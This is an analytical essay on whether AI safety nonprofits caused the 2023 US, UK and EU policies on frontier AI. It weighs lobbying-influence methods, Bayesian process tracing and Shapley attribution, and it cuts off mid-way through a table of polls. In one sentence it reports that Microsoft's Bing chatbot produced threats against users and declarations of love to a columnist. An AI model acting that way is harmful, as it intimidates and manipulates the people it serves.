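# How Much of 2023's AI Policy Can Be Credited to AI Safety Nonprofits

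## What governments decided on AI in 2023 and who was pressing them

In the second half of 2023, governments in the United States and Europe made four decisions aimed wholly or partly at the most capable general AI models. In July the White House obtained voluntary promises from seven AI companies. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies a long list of instructions on AI, and two days later 28 countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. In December EU negotiators agreed on rules for foundation models. These are models, like the one behind ChatGPT, that one developer trains and many others adapt to their own uses.

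By then, a few nonprofits had spent years warning that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, or even human extinction. People disagree about how much of the year's policy these groups brought about, and most of the people who know the events well have a stake in the answer. Advocates depend on donors, and a policy they can take credit for is evidence that the donations had an effect.

Critics describe the same influence as capture. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), relaying the story in Fortune, called the influence covert. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that it had not been actively involved in choosing or placing the fellows.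 In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), wrote to the research organisation RAND that it "apparently had an outsized role" in drafting Biden's order.

Officials give a different account. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, had come to the White House from a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded. He told the Washington Examiner that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff" (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026). These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an official can choose freely from options that somebody else wrote. Cruz, who opposed the order, had as much reason to overstate RAND's role as RAND had to understate it.

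### What the four decisions contain

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary promises, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out in full. These included having testers attack their models to find faults (red-teaming), guarding unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and developing ways to mark AI-made images and sound. The tests were to cover whether models could help with weapons or hacking or copy themselves, as well as bias and discrimination. Promises about particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than any already released, so they did not apply to products then on sale. The document contains no penalties, and the companies meant the promises to last until regulations covered the same issues. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New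 AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the companies did not say whether a bad test result would stop a release, or how they would decide whether to publish a model's weights.

Executive Order 14110 is far longer and broader. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) opens with eight principles, only one of which is safety and security; others concern workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. An executive order directs the agencies under the president, so AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes this one as applying mainly to government. But Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. It relied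 on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The companies had to report their training activities, how they protected the model weights, and their red-team results.

Until the department set its own criteria, the reporting duty was based on a compute threshold. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. A cluster of that size running at its theoretical peak would take between eleven and twelve days to reach 10^26 operations. The section required reports but not permission to train or release a model.

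The wording of the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November is close to the safety nonprofits' concerns. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories, including China and the United States, recognise a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and mention problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". But they only "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", and each country can classify risks in its own way. Kinnard (2023) reported in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* that binding regulation was not among the summit's goals. A day later, a smaller group without China endorsed working with AI companies to test models, in a separate statement recorded in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

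Only the EU's agreement of 8 December was on its way to becoming law. It was part of the AI Act, a bill covering AI in general, and the final text replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". According to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*, every developer of such a model would have to draw up technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they found, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. The general fine for breaking obligations other than the Act's outright bans would be up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*. *The AI Act is coming*, a summary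 by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the two tiers of obligations as a compromise with governments that had wanted codes of conduct, though the Brussels news service Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach had mostly prevailed. Parliament did not approve the Act until March 2024, and the member states followed in May, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024).

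Three years later, the four have fared very differently. The White House commitments remain voluntary and last until regulations on the same issues take effect. A new order revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The Bletchley Declaration is still a statement of intent and has gained one adherent, New Zealand, which joined in October 2024. The EU's model rules have been enforceable since 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

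### From ChatGPT to the EU deal

Some of the official work began before ChatGPT's release. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and in 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles on harms such as discrimination. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, issued a voluntary framework for managing AI risks six months before the companies' commitments. The best single record of the meetings that led up to those commitments is the White House fact sheet reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

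| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which has an estimated 100 million monthly users by January | Gstrein and colleagues |
| January 2023 | NIST publishes its AI Risk Management Framework | EPIC |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models | The letter itself |
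| May | Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris meet the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | AGORA |
| May | The Center for AI Safety publishes a statement on the risk of extinction from AI | Politico |
| 14 June | The European Parliament adopts its version of the AI Act, with a definition of foundation models | Gstrein and colleagues |
| June | Biden meets AI experts and researchers in San Francisco | AGORA |
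| July | Harris meets consumer, labour and civil rights leaders | AGORA |
| 21 July | Seven companies make the White House commitments; the White House says it is developing an executive order | AGORA |
| 26 July | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launch the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Ee and O'Brien |
| September | Senators hold a closed AI Insight Forum with technology executives and researchers | Politico |
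| 30 October | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Federal Register |
| 1 November | 28 countries and the EU issue the Bletchley Declaration | UK government |
| 10 November | Germany, France and Italy oppose Parliament's approach to foundation models, and the EU talks stall | Hogan Lovells |
| 6 December | Final EU talks begin; negotiators settle the foundation-model rules within 22 hours | Agence Europe |
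| 8 December | Negotiators agree on the whole AI Act | Gstrein and colleagues |

ChatGPT, both open letters and the chief executives' visit to the White House all came before the four decisions, so the order of events fits almost any explanation. It does rule out some of the bolder claims. No 2023 campaign can account for the existence of the AI Act, because the bill was already two years old. Arab News' *EU reaches a deal on the world's first comprehensive AI rules* explains that the bill first dealt with specific uses of AI and that lawmakers later pushed to extend it to foundation models. The dispute is over who deserves credit for that extension. Likewise, the White House was already working on an executive order by 21 July, so anyone who lobbied for one after that date could have affected its content or timing but did not give the White House the idea.

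### Four possible causes

Both the safety nonprofits and the frontier labs may have influenced what governments decided. Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable general models, in 2023 chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They had direct access to heads of government, and some of them asked for regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to license companies developing advanced AI. But the labs did not all agree on licensing. Politico quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposing licences because the policy "looks like picking winners".

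The public could become alarmed about AI without any organisation prompting it. Tens of millions of people tried ChatGPT within weeks of its release, technology journalists covered it heavily, and politicians could expect voters to ask what they were doing about it. But public alarm is hard to separate from advocacy, because nonprofits wrote the open letters that added to it.

Officials themselves were another possible source of pressure. The White House had published its Blueprint before ChatGPT was released, and the European Parliament already had a bill it could amend. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who called the Bletchley summit, said in remarks reported by Kinnard that AI might pose a risk on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war, and that leaders therefore had "a responsibility to act". He appears to have been sincere, but his remarks don't show who had persuaded him.

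The nonprofits had financial and personnel ties to the labs. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic in 2021. Politico reported that an Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board in 2023 and that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was a trustee of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### Which groups count as safety nonprofits

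In the narrow sense, a safety nonprofit is one whose main concern is catastrophic or extinction risk from advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety qualify, as does Open Philanthropy's AI programme, as a funder. (The foundation, which Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna finance, was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.) The narrow sense excludes present-harms groups, such as the AI Now Institute and the privacy group EPIC, which work on harms AI already causes through bias, surveillance or fraud. Much of Executive Order 14110 deals with these groups' subjects, so evidence that "civil society" shaped the order may not show that safety nonprofits did.

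The broad sense also includes think tanks that take money for work on catastrophic risk but do much else, and these are harder to classify. RAND, a large research organisation with a long history in defence, received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Its spokesman told Politico that the money had no bearing on its recommendations. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Buchanan had worked, drew almost all its funding from Open Philanthropy, yet some of its researchers concentrate on present harms. CSET looks more like a safety nonprofit than RAND does if the two are judged by their funding, but less like one if they are judged by what RAND's chief executive was telling Congress in 2023.

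The Center for Humane Technology is hard to classify for a different reason. It became known for criticising social media, and when its founders turned to AI in 2023, they warned about fake content and social breakdown as well as catastrophe. It fits the broad sense slightly better than the narrow one.

Whether safety nonprofits get credit for an event can depend on how they are defined. RAND staff gave the White House draft text for the order, particularly for the section that put new reporting duties on AI developers, according to Politico reporting cited in Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee letter. Safety nonprofits therefore helped write that section if the definition is broad enough to include RAND. The narrow definition excludes RAND as a defence think tank, so the safety nonprofits' contribution is only a grant from Open Philanthropy that may or may not have changed what RAND's staff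 wrote.

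## How to tell whether advocacy caused a policy

Whether Open Philanthropy's money changed what RAND's staff wrote depends on what they would have written without it, which nobody can observe. Every claim of influence has this problem. A cause's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that cause. If a nonprofit campaigns for a rule that the government would have adopted anyway, on the same day and in the same words, the campaign has no counterfactual effect, however good it was.

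Studies of lobbying give some idea of what to expect in any particular case. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues for four years, drawing on interviews with more than 300 lobbyists and officials. The issues were chosen at random from those that interest groups in Washington were working on between 1999 and 2002. Policy changed on only 41% of them. The book found that differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts, though when advocates won, policy tended to change a good deal. A claim that a few nonprofits redirected a government therefore starts out somewhat unlikely. But most of the 98 issues involved Congress, and the sample may have undercounted matters that agencies handled alone, so it is an imperfect guide to an executive order.

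### Occurrence, timing and content

A cause can affect whether a policy happens, when it happens or what it contains. One of the 98 issues shows how little control even a popular campaign can have over whether and when a policy happens. In 2000 nearly 100 groups supported a bill to abolish a 3% federal tax on telephone service. The bill had no organised opponents, and only two members of the House voted against it. Senate leaders had other priorities and postponed it. By the next Congress the budget surplus had disappeared, and the bill died in committee.

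Advocates usually have more effect on a policy's content than on whether a government acts at all. The decision to act depends on elections, budgets, sudden events and the priorities of a few leaders, which many people are trying to influence. Once leaders have decided to act, somebody has to settle the definitions, thresholds and deadlines, often quickly and with few outsiders watching. A group that offers usable text then has an advantage, even if it had no part in the decision to act. Baumgartner and colleagues found that groups and friendly officials often work as a team. The officials can put a subject on the agenda, and the groups have the staff time to do research. This division of work suggests that advocates have more effect on content, but nobody has counted which kind of effect is more common.

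Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, points out that a law may pass with hardly any lobbying because interest groups had already shaped the proposal before the European Commission adopted it. Groups can also influence who is chosen to make such decisions. Someone who looked only at the final months before a law passed would miss both kinds of influence.

Effects on a policy's content are not necessarily small, either. Dür describes a case study of oil companies that kept the EU from setting up a compensation fund for oil spills. The study still concluded that the companies were not particularly influential, because their influence "only touched upon technical questions", but Dür objects that they got what they wanted. The threshold of 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110 is also a technical detail, but it determined which companies had to report.

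Timing is the easiest of the three to overlook. A count of rules that would never have existed without a campaign leaves out a rule that the campaign brought forward by a year. Epidemiologists have a similar problem with a workplace allergen that brings on asthma early in people who would have developed it eventually. According to *Causal models in epidemiology*, the usual formulas cannot account for such cases and so tend to underestimate the harm. In politics, a delay can also prevent a policy altogether. Biden signed his order less than fifteen months before a new president revoked it, so a fifteen-month delay would have meant no order.

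### Comparing demands with outcomes

One way to measure influence is to compare the final policy with what each group asked for. Political scientists call this preference attainment. It doesn't require a record of the lobbying, so it can detect secret influence. Researchers can also apply it to many decisions at once, which lets some of the errors cancel out.

Its main weakness is that a group can get what it wanted by luck. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute wanted governments to regulate the most capable AI models, and OpenAI's chief executive had asked Congress to license their developers. Any binding rule for those models would improve both organisations' scores, even if officials had ignored them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of public comments on US AI policy, repeats the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a match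 between a rule and a group's preferences does not establish that the group captured the regulator. It adds that large computational studies have found at best weak associations between what commenters request and what final rules contain.

The result also depends on the starting point. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) reports that assessments of success depend on whether researchers consider the "reversion point", the rule that would apply if negotiators agreed on nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strictness runs from 0 to 10, a group wants 10, and the law comes out at 6. If the reversion point was 0, policy moved six points in the group's direction. If it was 5, policy moved one point. In either case, someone else may have caused the change.

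Groups with extreme demands tend to score badly on measures of influence. Dür mentions a study of the 1992 UN climate convention that rated the United States as substantially less influential than the EU or Japan. He suggests this may be because the method measured how close each party's position was to the final text, when it should have measured how far each party had moved the text toward its position. A nonprofit that asked for a six-month pause in AI training and got a reporting rule would have the same problem. Its demand might have made reporting look moderate, or officials might have ignored it, but its score would be the same either way. Leaving out the demands that governments refused wouldn't solve this, because every group would then look successful.

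Scores can also change quickly. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels. In February 2023, its report *The lobbying ghost in the machine* credited a "lobby blitz" by technology companies with getting the results they wanted. The evidence was that both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had put off the question of regulating general-purpose AI. In December, negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose AI models, so a researcher using the same method then would have reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

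### Shared wording

A text match between a group's proposal and the final legal text seems to be better evidence, because people seldom write the same long sentence independently. *Beholden to lobbies?* (Fraczek, 2013) reported on LobbyPlag, a website whose founders said that members of the European Parliament sometimes copied and pasted from lobbyists' proposals.

But two matching texts may have a common source. Pagliari and Young (2020), in *Exploring Information Exchange among Interest Groups*, used a program to find shared passages in letters that groups sent to the European Commission. Letters from Austria's Federal Economic Chamber and the country's insurance industry association had several almost identical paragraphs. Both also quoted the same passage from an EU regulator, which a simple search would have counted as further evidence of contact between the groups. Pagliari and Young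 filtered out such cases as well as they could, but they still could not tell whether one group had supplied the text to the other, the two had written it together, or both had taken it from somebody else.

Nonprofits and policymakers drew on many of the same sources in 2023. "Red-teaming", for example, was already a standard term in computer security, so its appearance in both a nonprofit's proposal and the White House commitments is weak evidence that the proposal influenced the commitments. An unusual number or definition that appeared in both would be better evidence.

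A published draft helps to show the direction of influence. *Does Access Mean Success?* (Logeart, 2024) studied 482 European Commission regulations for which the Commission had published a complete draft and then invited comments. It treated each draft as the text the Commission would have adopted without the comments, and used plagiarism detection and GPT-4 to find changes that matched requests in the 129,153 comments. Comments from organisations that had met senior Commission officials were 25% more likely to succeed than similar comments from organisations that had not.

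Comparing a draft with the final policy is about as close as anyone gets to observing what would have happened without the advocacy, though it misses whatever a group achieved before the draft came out. It also requires a public draft. The EU's AI Act went through several public versions, so researchers can at least see when a clause entered the text, but the White House published no draft of Executive Order 14110 for comment.

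Programs can also compare meanings instead of words, which catches paraphrases but produces weaker evidence. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) used this method to look for links between members' speeches and lobbies' position papers. It had no verified list of real links to check its results against, so it relied on indirect signs, such as which lobbies the members retweeted. A lobbyist who persuades an official over lunch may also leave no matching text.

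### Reconstructing one decision

Process tracing tests a causal claim within a single case by looking for the evidence that each rival explanation predicts. Researchers find out what a group wanted, which officials it met, what those officials did next and whether the group was pleased with the result. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011), a standard introduction, explains the method with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer dies of a blow to the head.

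An explanation has to pass a hoop test to remain in contention, but passing does not prove it. In the story, suspicion falls on Fitzroy Simpson, an outsider who has been hanging around the stable for racing tips. Somebody drugged the stable boy with opium and hid the taste with curry. Only a member of the trainer's household could have put curry in the boy's dinner, so the theory that Simpson drugged him fails a hoop test.

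Passing a smoking-gun test strongly confirms an explanation, but failing one weakens it only slightly. The curry is a smoking gun for the theory that the plot began in the trainer's household. If Holmes had never learned what the boy ate, that theory would still have been possible.

The claim that a 2023 campaign brought about the AI Act fails a hoop test, because the bill was older than the campaign. A smoking gun might be an email in which a group sent an official an unusual clause before it appeared in any government draft. The text that RAND staff reportedly gave the White House could be such evidence, but only of influence on what the executive order said.

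How much a clue proves depends on what else one knows. The dead trainer was carrying a surgical knife. Collier notes that this is a smoking gun for a plan to harm the horse only if the knife was a very strange thing for him to have. If it was only a bit unusual, it is what Collier calls a straw in the wind, which makes the theory more plausible without confirming it. Likewise, a clause may look distinctive to someone who has not read the other proposals from the time. In a 2019 addendum, Collier also warns that rival explanations can both be true. Even if an official wanted a rule before any nonprofit mentioned it, a nonprofit may still have influenced what the rule said.

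Bayes' rule puts numbers on this reasoning. One starts with the odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a group influenced a clause, or odds of 1 to 1. She then finds an email from the group to the official who wrote it. She thinks she had a 60% chance of finding such an email if the group had influenced the clause and a 20% chance if it had not. The email is three times as likely if the group influenced the clause, so the odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. If she had searched and found no email, that result would have been half as likely if the group had influenced the clause (40% versus 80%),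 and her estimate would have dropped to 33%. A colleague who started at 20% would reach only 43% after seeing the same email.

A second piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the researcher's confidence from 75% to 90%, but only if it is independent of the first. Senator Cruz's letter relies on Politico for the claim about RAND's draft text, so the letter and Politico's reporting count as one piece of evidence.

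Dür thinks process tracing tends to underestimate influence. Researchers rarely have documents for every step between a group's activity and a decision, and they may take a missing document to mean that nothing happened. Preference attainment tends to overestimate influence, so he recommends combining the two methods. He admits that nobody has a rule for what to do when their results differ.

### Witnesses with a stake in the answer

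Much of the evidence about 2023 is what people have said about it in interviews, press statements and reports. Political scientists collect such opinions more systematically by asking groups to rate their own influence or each other's, or by asking outside experts. A good respondent will consider every way a group might have had an effect, including ones a researcher would not think to check. But the answers measure reputation rather than actual influence. Dür found that NGOs working on European trade policy complained about the influence of business, while business lobbyists complained about the power of NGOs. Outside experts may also be repeating what they have read.

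Advocates have to show their donors results, but the link between advocacy and any result can be elusive and indirect, according to an essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. A nonprofit that attended one meeting before a favourable decision is under some pressure to describe the meeting as important. A later article in the same publication quotes Steve Teles and Mark Schmitt, who argue that people should treat evaluating advocacy as "trained judgment", not as a scientific method. They may well be right, but donors then have to rely on the evaluator's judgment.

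Dür notes that groups also sometimes play down their influence to avoid provoking opponents. By October 2023, newspapers were describing a covert network of AI advisers in Washington. From then on, a safety nonprofit had reason to play down its influence in public, even if it also had reason to boast about it to donors.

Critics and journalists look for scandal. Baumgartner and colleagues remark that ordinary lobbying is less newsworthy than egregious influence-peddling, and research based on news coverage can have the same slant. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes a project that found 27 patterns of "corporate capture" in news articles about major AI events. Such a list can show which tactics to look for, but not how often they worked.

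Meeting counts have a similar limitation. Corporate Europe Observatory calculated that 66% of the meetings members of the European Parliament held on the AI Act in 2023 were with corporate interests, as were 86% of those held by high-level Commission officials. These figures are good evidence of unequal access but weaker evidence of influence, because lobbyists spend much of their time with officials who already agree with them. A company that is losing an argument may also ask for more meetings.

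Officials like to present decisions as their own. Dür quotes a research survey that contrasts interest groups' boasts with decision-makers' "equally vociferous claims of freedom from any outside influence". Ben Buchanan said he answered only to the president and senior White House staff. An official would say something like that whether or not outsiders had shaped the order, but it may also be true. About 40% of the advocates Baumgartner and colleagues identified were government officials, many of them pressing for policies they already believed in.

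When officials thank advocates, that is not much more reliable as evidence of influence than when officials deny being influenced. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that when agencies cited public comments, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. According to the analyst, agencies acknowledge comments partly to make their rules easier to defend in court.

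Some lobbying also goes unrecorded. When Baumgartner and colleagues did their research, US law required organisations to disclose their lobbying above a spending threshold, but it did not count testimony at hearings or campaigns to get citizens to contact Congress. Dür noted in 2008 that the EU had no comparable duty to register. Even now, a private conversation may leave no trace, unlike an open letter. Anyone relying on the record of 2023 will therefore probably overestimate how much the nonprofits' public campaigns mattered relative to the companies' private lobbying. They could also miss some of the nonprofits' own influence, which did not all come through open letters.

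Testimony is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest. A nonprofit that takes credit for a rule would probably have done so whether or not its advocacy caused the rule, so its claim should hardly change anyone's mind. The same claim would be stronger evidence if it came from a company lobbyist who had fought the rule and had nothing to gain from exaggerating the nonprofit's influence.

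### Why there is no single percentage

Even someone who knew every relevant probability would have to choose what to measure before saying what percentage of a policy the advocates caused. Suppose a rule has the following chances of passing, all of which are invented.

| Causes present | Chance that the rule passes |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT and advocates | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT alone | 0.50 |
| Advocates alone | 0.20 |
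| Neither | 0.05 |

Together, the advocates and ChatGPT raise the chance of the policy from 0.05 to 0.80, an increase of 0.75. Removing only the advocates lowers it by 0.30, to 0.50, and removing only ChatGPT lowers it by 0.60, to 0.20. These two drops add up to 0.90, which is more than the 0.75 increase the two causes produce together.

This happens because each cause makes the other more effective. Advocates add 0.15 in a world without ChatGPT and 0.30 in a world with it, perhaps because officials who have tried the product are more willing to listen. Removing either cause removes the extra 0.15, so adding the two losses counts it twice.

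The same thing happens in epidemiology. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the fractions of a disease attributed to several exposures may sum to more than 100%. According to *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, people have mistakenly taken a figure of about 25% for the main risk factors for breast cancer to imply that the other 75% of the disease has no known cause. In the example, 80% of the joint effect would disappear without ChatGPT (0.60 out of 0.75), and 40% would disappear without the advocates. It would be the same mistake to infer from the 80% that only 20% could depend on the advocates.

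The Shapley split, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides the combined effect of several causes into shares that add up to the total. Each cause's share is the average amount it adds across every possible order of introducing the causes. The advocates add 0.15 if they come first and 0.30 if they come second, so their share is 0.225. ChatGPT adds 0.45 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second, so its share is 0.525. The two shares sum to the total of 0.75.

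There are now several answers to the question of how much credit the advocates deserve:

| Question about the advocates | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the joint effect could they have produced alone? | 0.15 ÷ 0.75 | 20% |
| What is their Shapley share of it? | 0.225 ÷ 0.75 | 30% |
| Given that the rule passed, how likely is it that it would have failed without them? | 0.30 ÷ 0.80 | 37.5% |
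| How much of the joint effect would disappear without them? | 0.30 ÷ 0.75 | 40% |

The 37.5% figure rests on the assumption that advocacy never causes a rule to fail that would otherwise have passed. All four answers are correct. A donor deciding whether to pay for a similar campaign in similar conditions should look at the drop of 0.30 and compare it with what else the money could do. The Shapley split is better for dividing praise or blame, but it depends on how one lists the causes. For example, adding officials as a third cause, or counting each nonprofit separately, can change everybody's share.

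It is sometimes possible to say how much each of two causes contributed to an effect. In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, Sober (2010) gives the example of a particle accelerated by both gravity and electricity. Physicists can calculate each force separately and add them, so it makes sense to ask which contributed more. The effects of advocacy and public alarm can't be added this way, because the effect of each depends on how much there is of the other.

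Philosophers disagree about whether one cause of a particular event can be "more of a cause" than another. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) argue that it can, because people think about causes in degrees and doing so helps scientists decide which causes to focus on. Someone who accepts this could judge that the advocates mattered a lot, or only a little, and still doubt any exact percentage.

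Subtraction works worst in cases of overdetermination, where several causes were each enough to bring about the outcome. In a revised version of the invented example, the rule has a 0.95 chance of passing with ChatGPT alone, advocates alone or both, and a 0.05 chance with neither. Removing either one leaves the chance at 0.95. A sceptic can therefore truthfully say that the rule would have been just as likely without the advocates, and the advocates can say the same about ChatGPT. Removing both lowers the chance by 0.90, which the Shapley split divides equally, giving each 0.45.

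It is harder to credit advocacy for a policy's existence than for its contents, because a policy's existence is more likely to have several causes that would each have been enough alone. ChatGPT's popularity, AI companies' requests for regulation and officials' existing plans might each have been enough to produce some executive order on AI in 2023 or 2024. Far fewer things could have produced an order with a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations.

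## Public alarm: ChatGPT, the open letters and the polls

Whether ChatGPT's popularity was enough by itself to get leaders' attention depends partly on how subjects reach them. Leaders can take up only a few new subjects a year, so they never take up most of the problems that experts bring them. News coverage improves a subject's chances. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) revisits a classic study by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, which found that the news media have a good deal of influence over which subjects people think about but less over their opinions on those subjects.

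Pressure on officials can come from voters or from a smaller circle of experts, executives and colleagues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions largely determine policy. AI was such an issue in 2023. Most Americans wanted the government to regulate it, but fewer than 1% considered it the most important political issue, according to *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (AI Impacts, 2023). Public alarm therefore made it easier for leaders to act on AI, since they could expect approval, but they probably would not have lost many votes by doing nothing.

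### Six months of news

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, a little over two months after ChatGPT's release. In long conversations, the chatbot produced threats against users and, in one case, declarations of love to a New York Times columnist. The press covered this heavily, and no nonprofit was involved. OpenAI then released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March.

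The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, dated 22 March, called on AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in Time magazine for shutting AI development down. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google to warn about the dangers of AI.

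On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, also signed.

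Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, attributes that spring's rapid rise in interest in existential risk largely to GPT-4 and the four events that followed it. People at safety nonprofits were behind all of these events except Hinton's departure, which was his own decision. But the pause letter came only eight days after GPT-4, so it is very hard to separate their effects. The letter was also partly a reaction to GPT-4, since it asked developers to pause training of more powerful systems, so some of its effect was due to the model.

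### News coverage and searches

The best measurement of news coverage comes from *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024). It covers 5,846 articles mentioning AI, published by 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites in the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, which is a little over sixfold, not tenfold as stated in the abstract. The increase began around the end of November, almost four months before the pause letter.

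The letter may have kept the coverage going, and the averages can't rule that out because the second period includes April and May. The extinction statement can have added almost nothing to the averages because it came out one day before the period ended. AI was a major news story before either letter and would have been one without them.

Search data are harder to interpret. AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* suggests that ChatGPT drove searches for AI in general. AI alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, was still about as obscure a subject as colonising the moon. Searches about it had roughly quadrupled in two years, but they showed no obvious jump when ChatGPT came out.

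Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through both letters and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides connected with chatbots. These results suit Trippenbach and colleagues' argument that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. They also seem to conflict with the rapid rise in interest that Grunewald reported. The two findings are compatible if interest in existential risk multiplied from a very small base, which would look dramatic on a chart of that subject alone and flat on a chart that included a popular one.

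### Whether people were worried before the letters

Pollsters asked most of their questions only once, so the results are poor evidence of change. *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (Reuters, 2023) reported the most quoted figure of the spring, from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults. Ipsos asked whether AI's uncontrollable effects could be so harmful as to risk humankind's future. The poll came out in mid-May, after the pause letter and Hinton's departure and before the extinction statement, but there was no earlier round to compare it with. Reuters credited ChatGPT with bringing AI to the forefront of public discussion.

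Polls that repeated a question are more useful. Monmouth University (2023) telephoned 805 American adults in late January 2023 and asked some of the same questions as in 2015. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) is based on a survey of 11,201 adults that ended on 6 August. YouGov asked 20,810 Americans in early April whether they were concerned that AI would end the human race. It asked 1,989 more in November for *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023).

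In Britain, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence…* (2023) continued a series in which people choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group with roots in effective altruism, asked Americans in April and again on 2 and 3 June how much they worried about AI in their daily lives. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), which AI Impacts updated until January 2024, lists two more pairs of results, from Economist/YouGov and Data for Progress.

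| Poll | Earlier result | Later result | Main events in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University: worried that AI could threaten the human race's existence (US) | 44%, April 2015 | 55%, January 2023 | ChatGPT |
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (US) | 38%, December 2022 | 52%, August 2023 | Bing, GPT-4, both letters |
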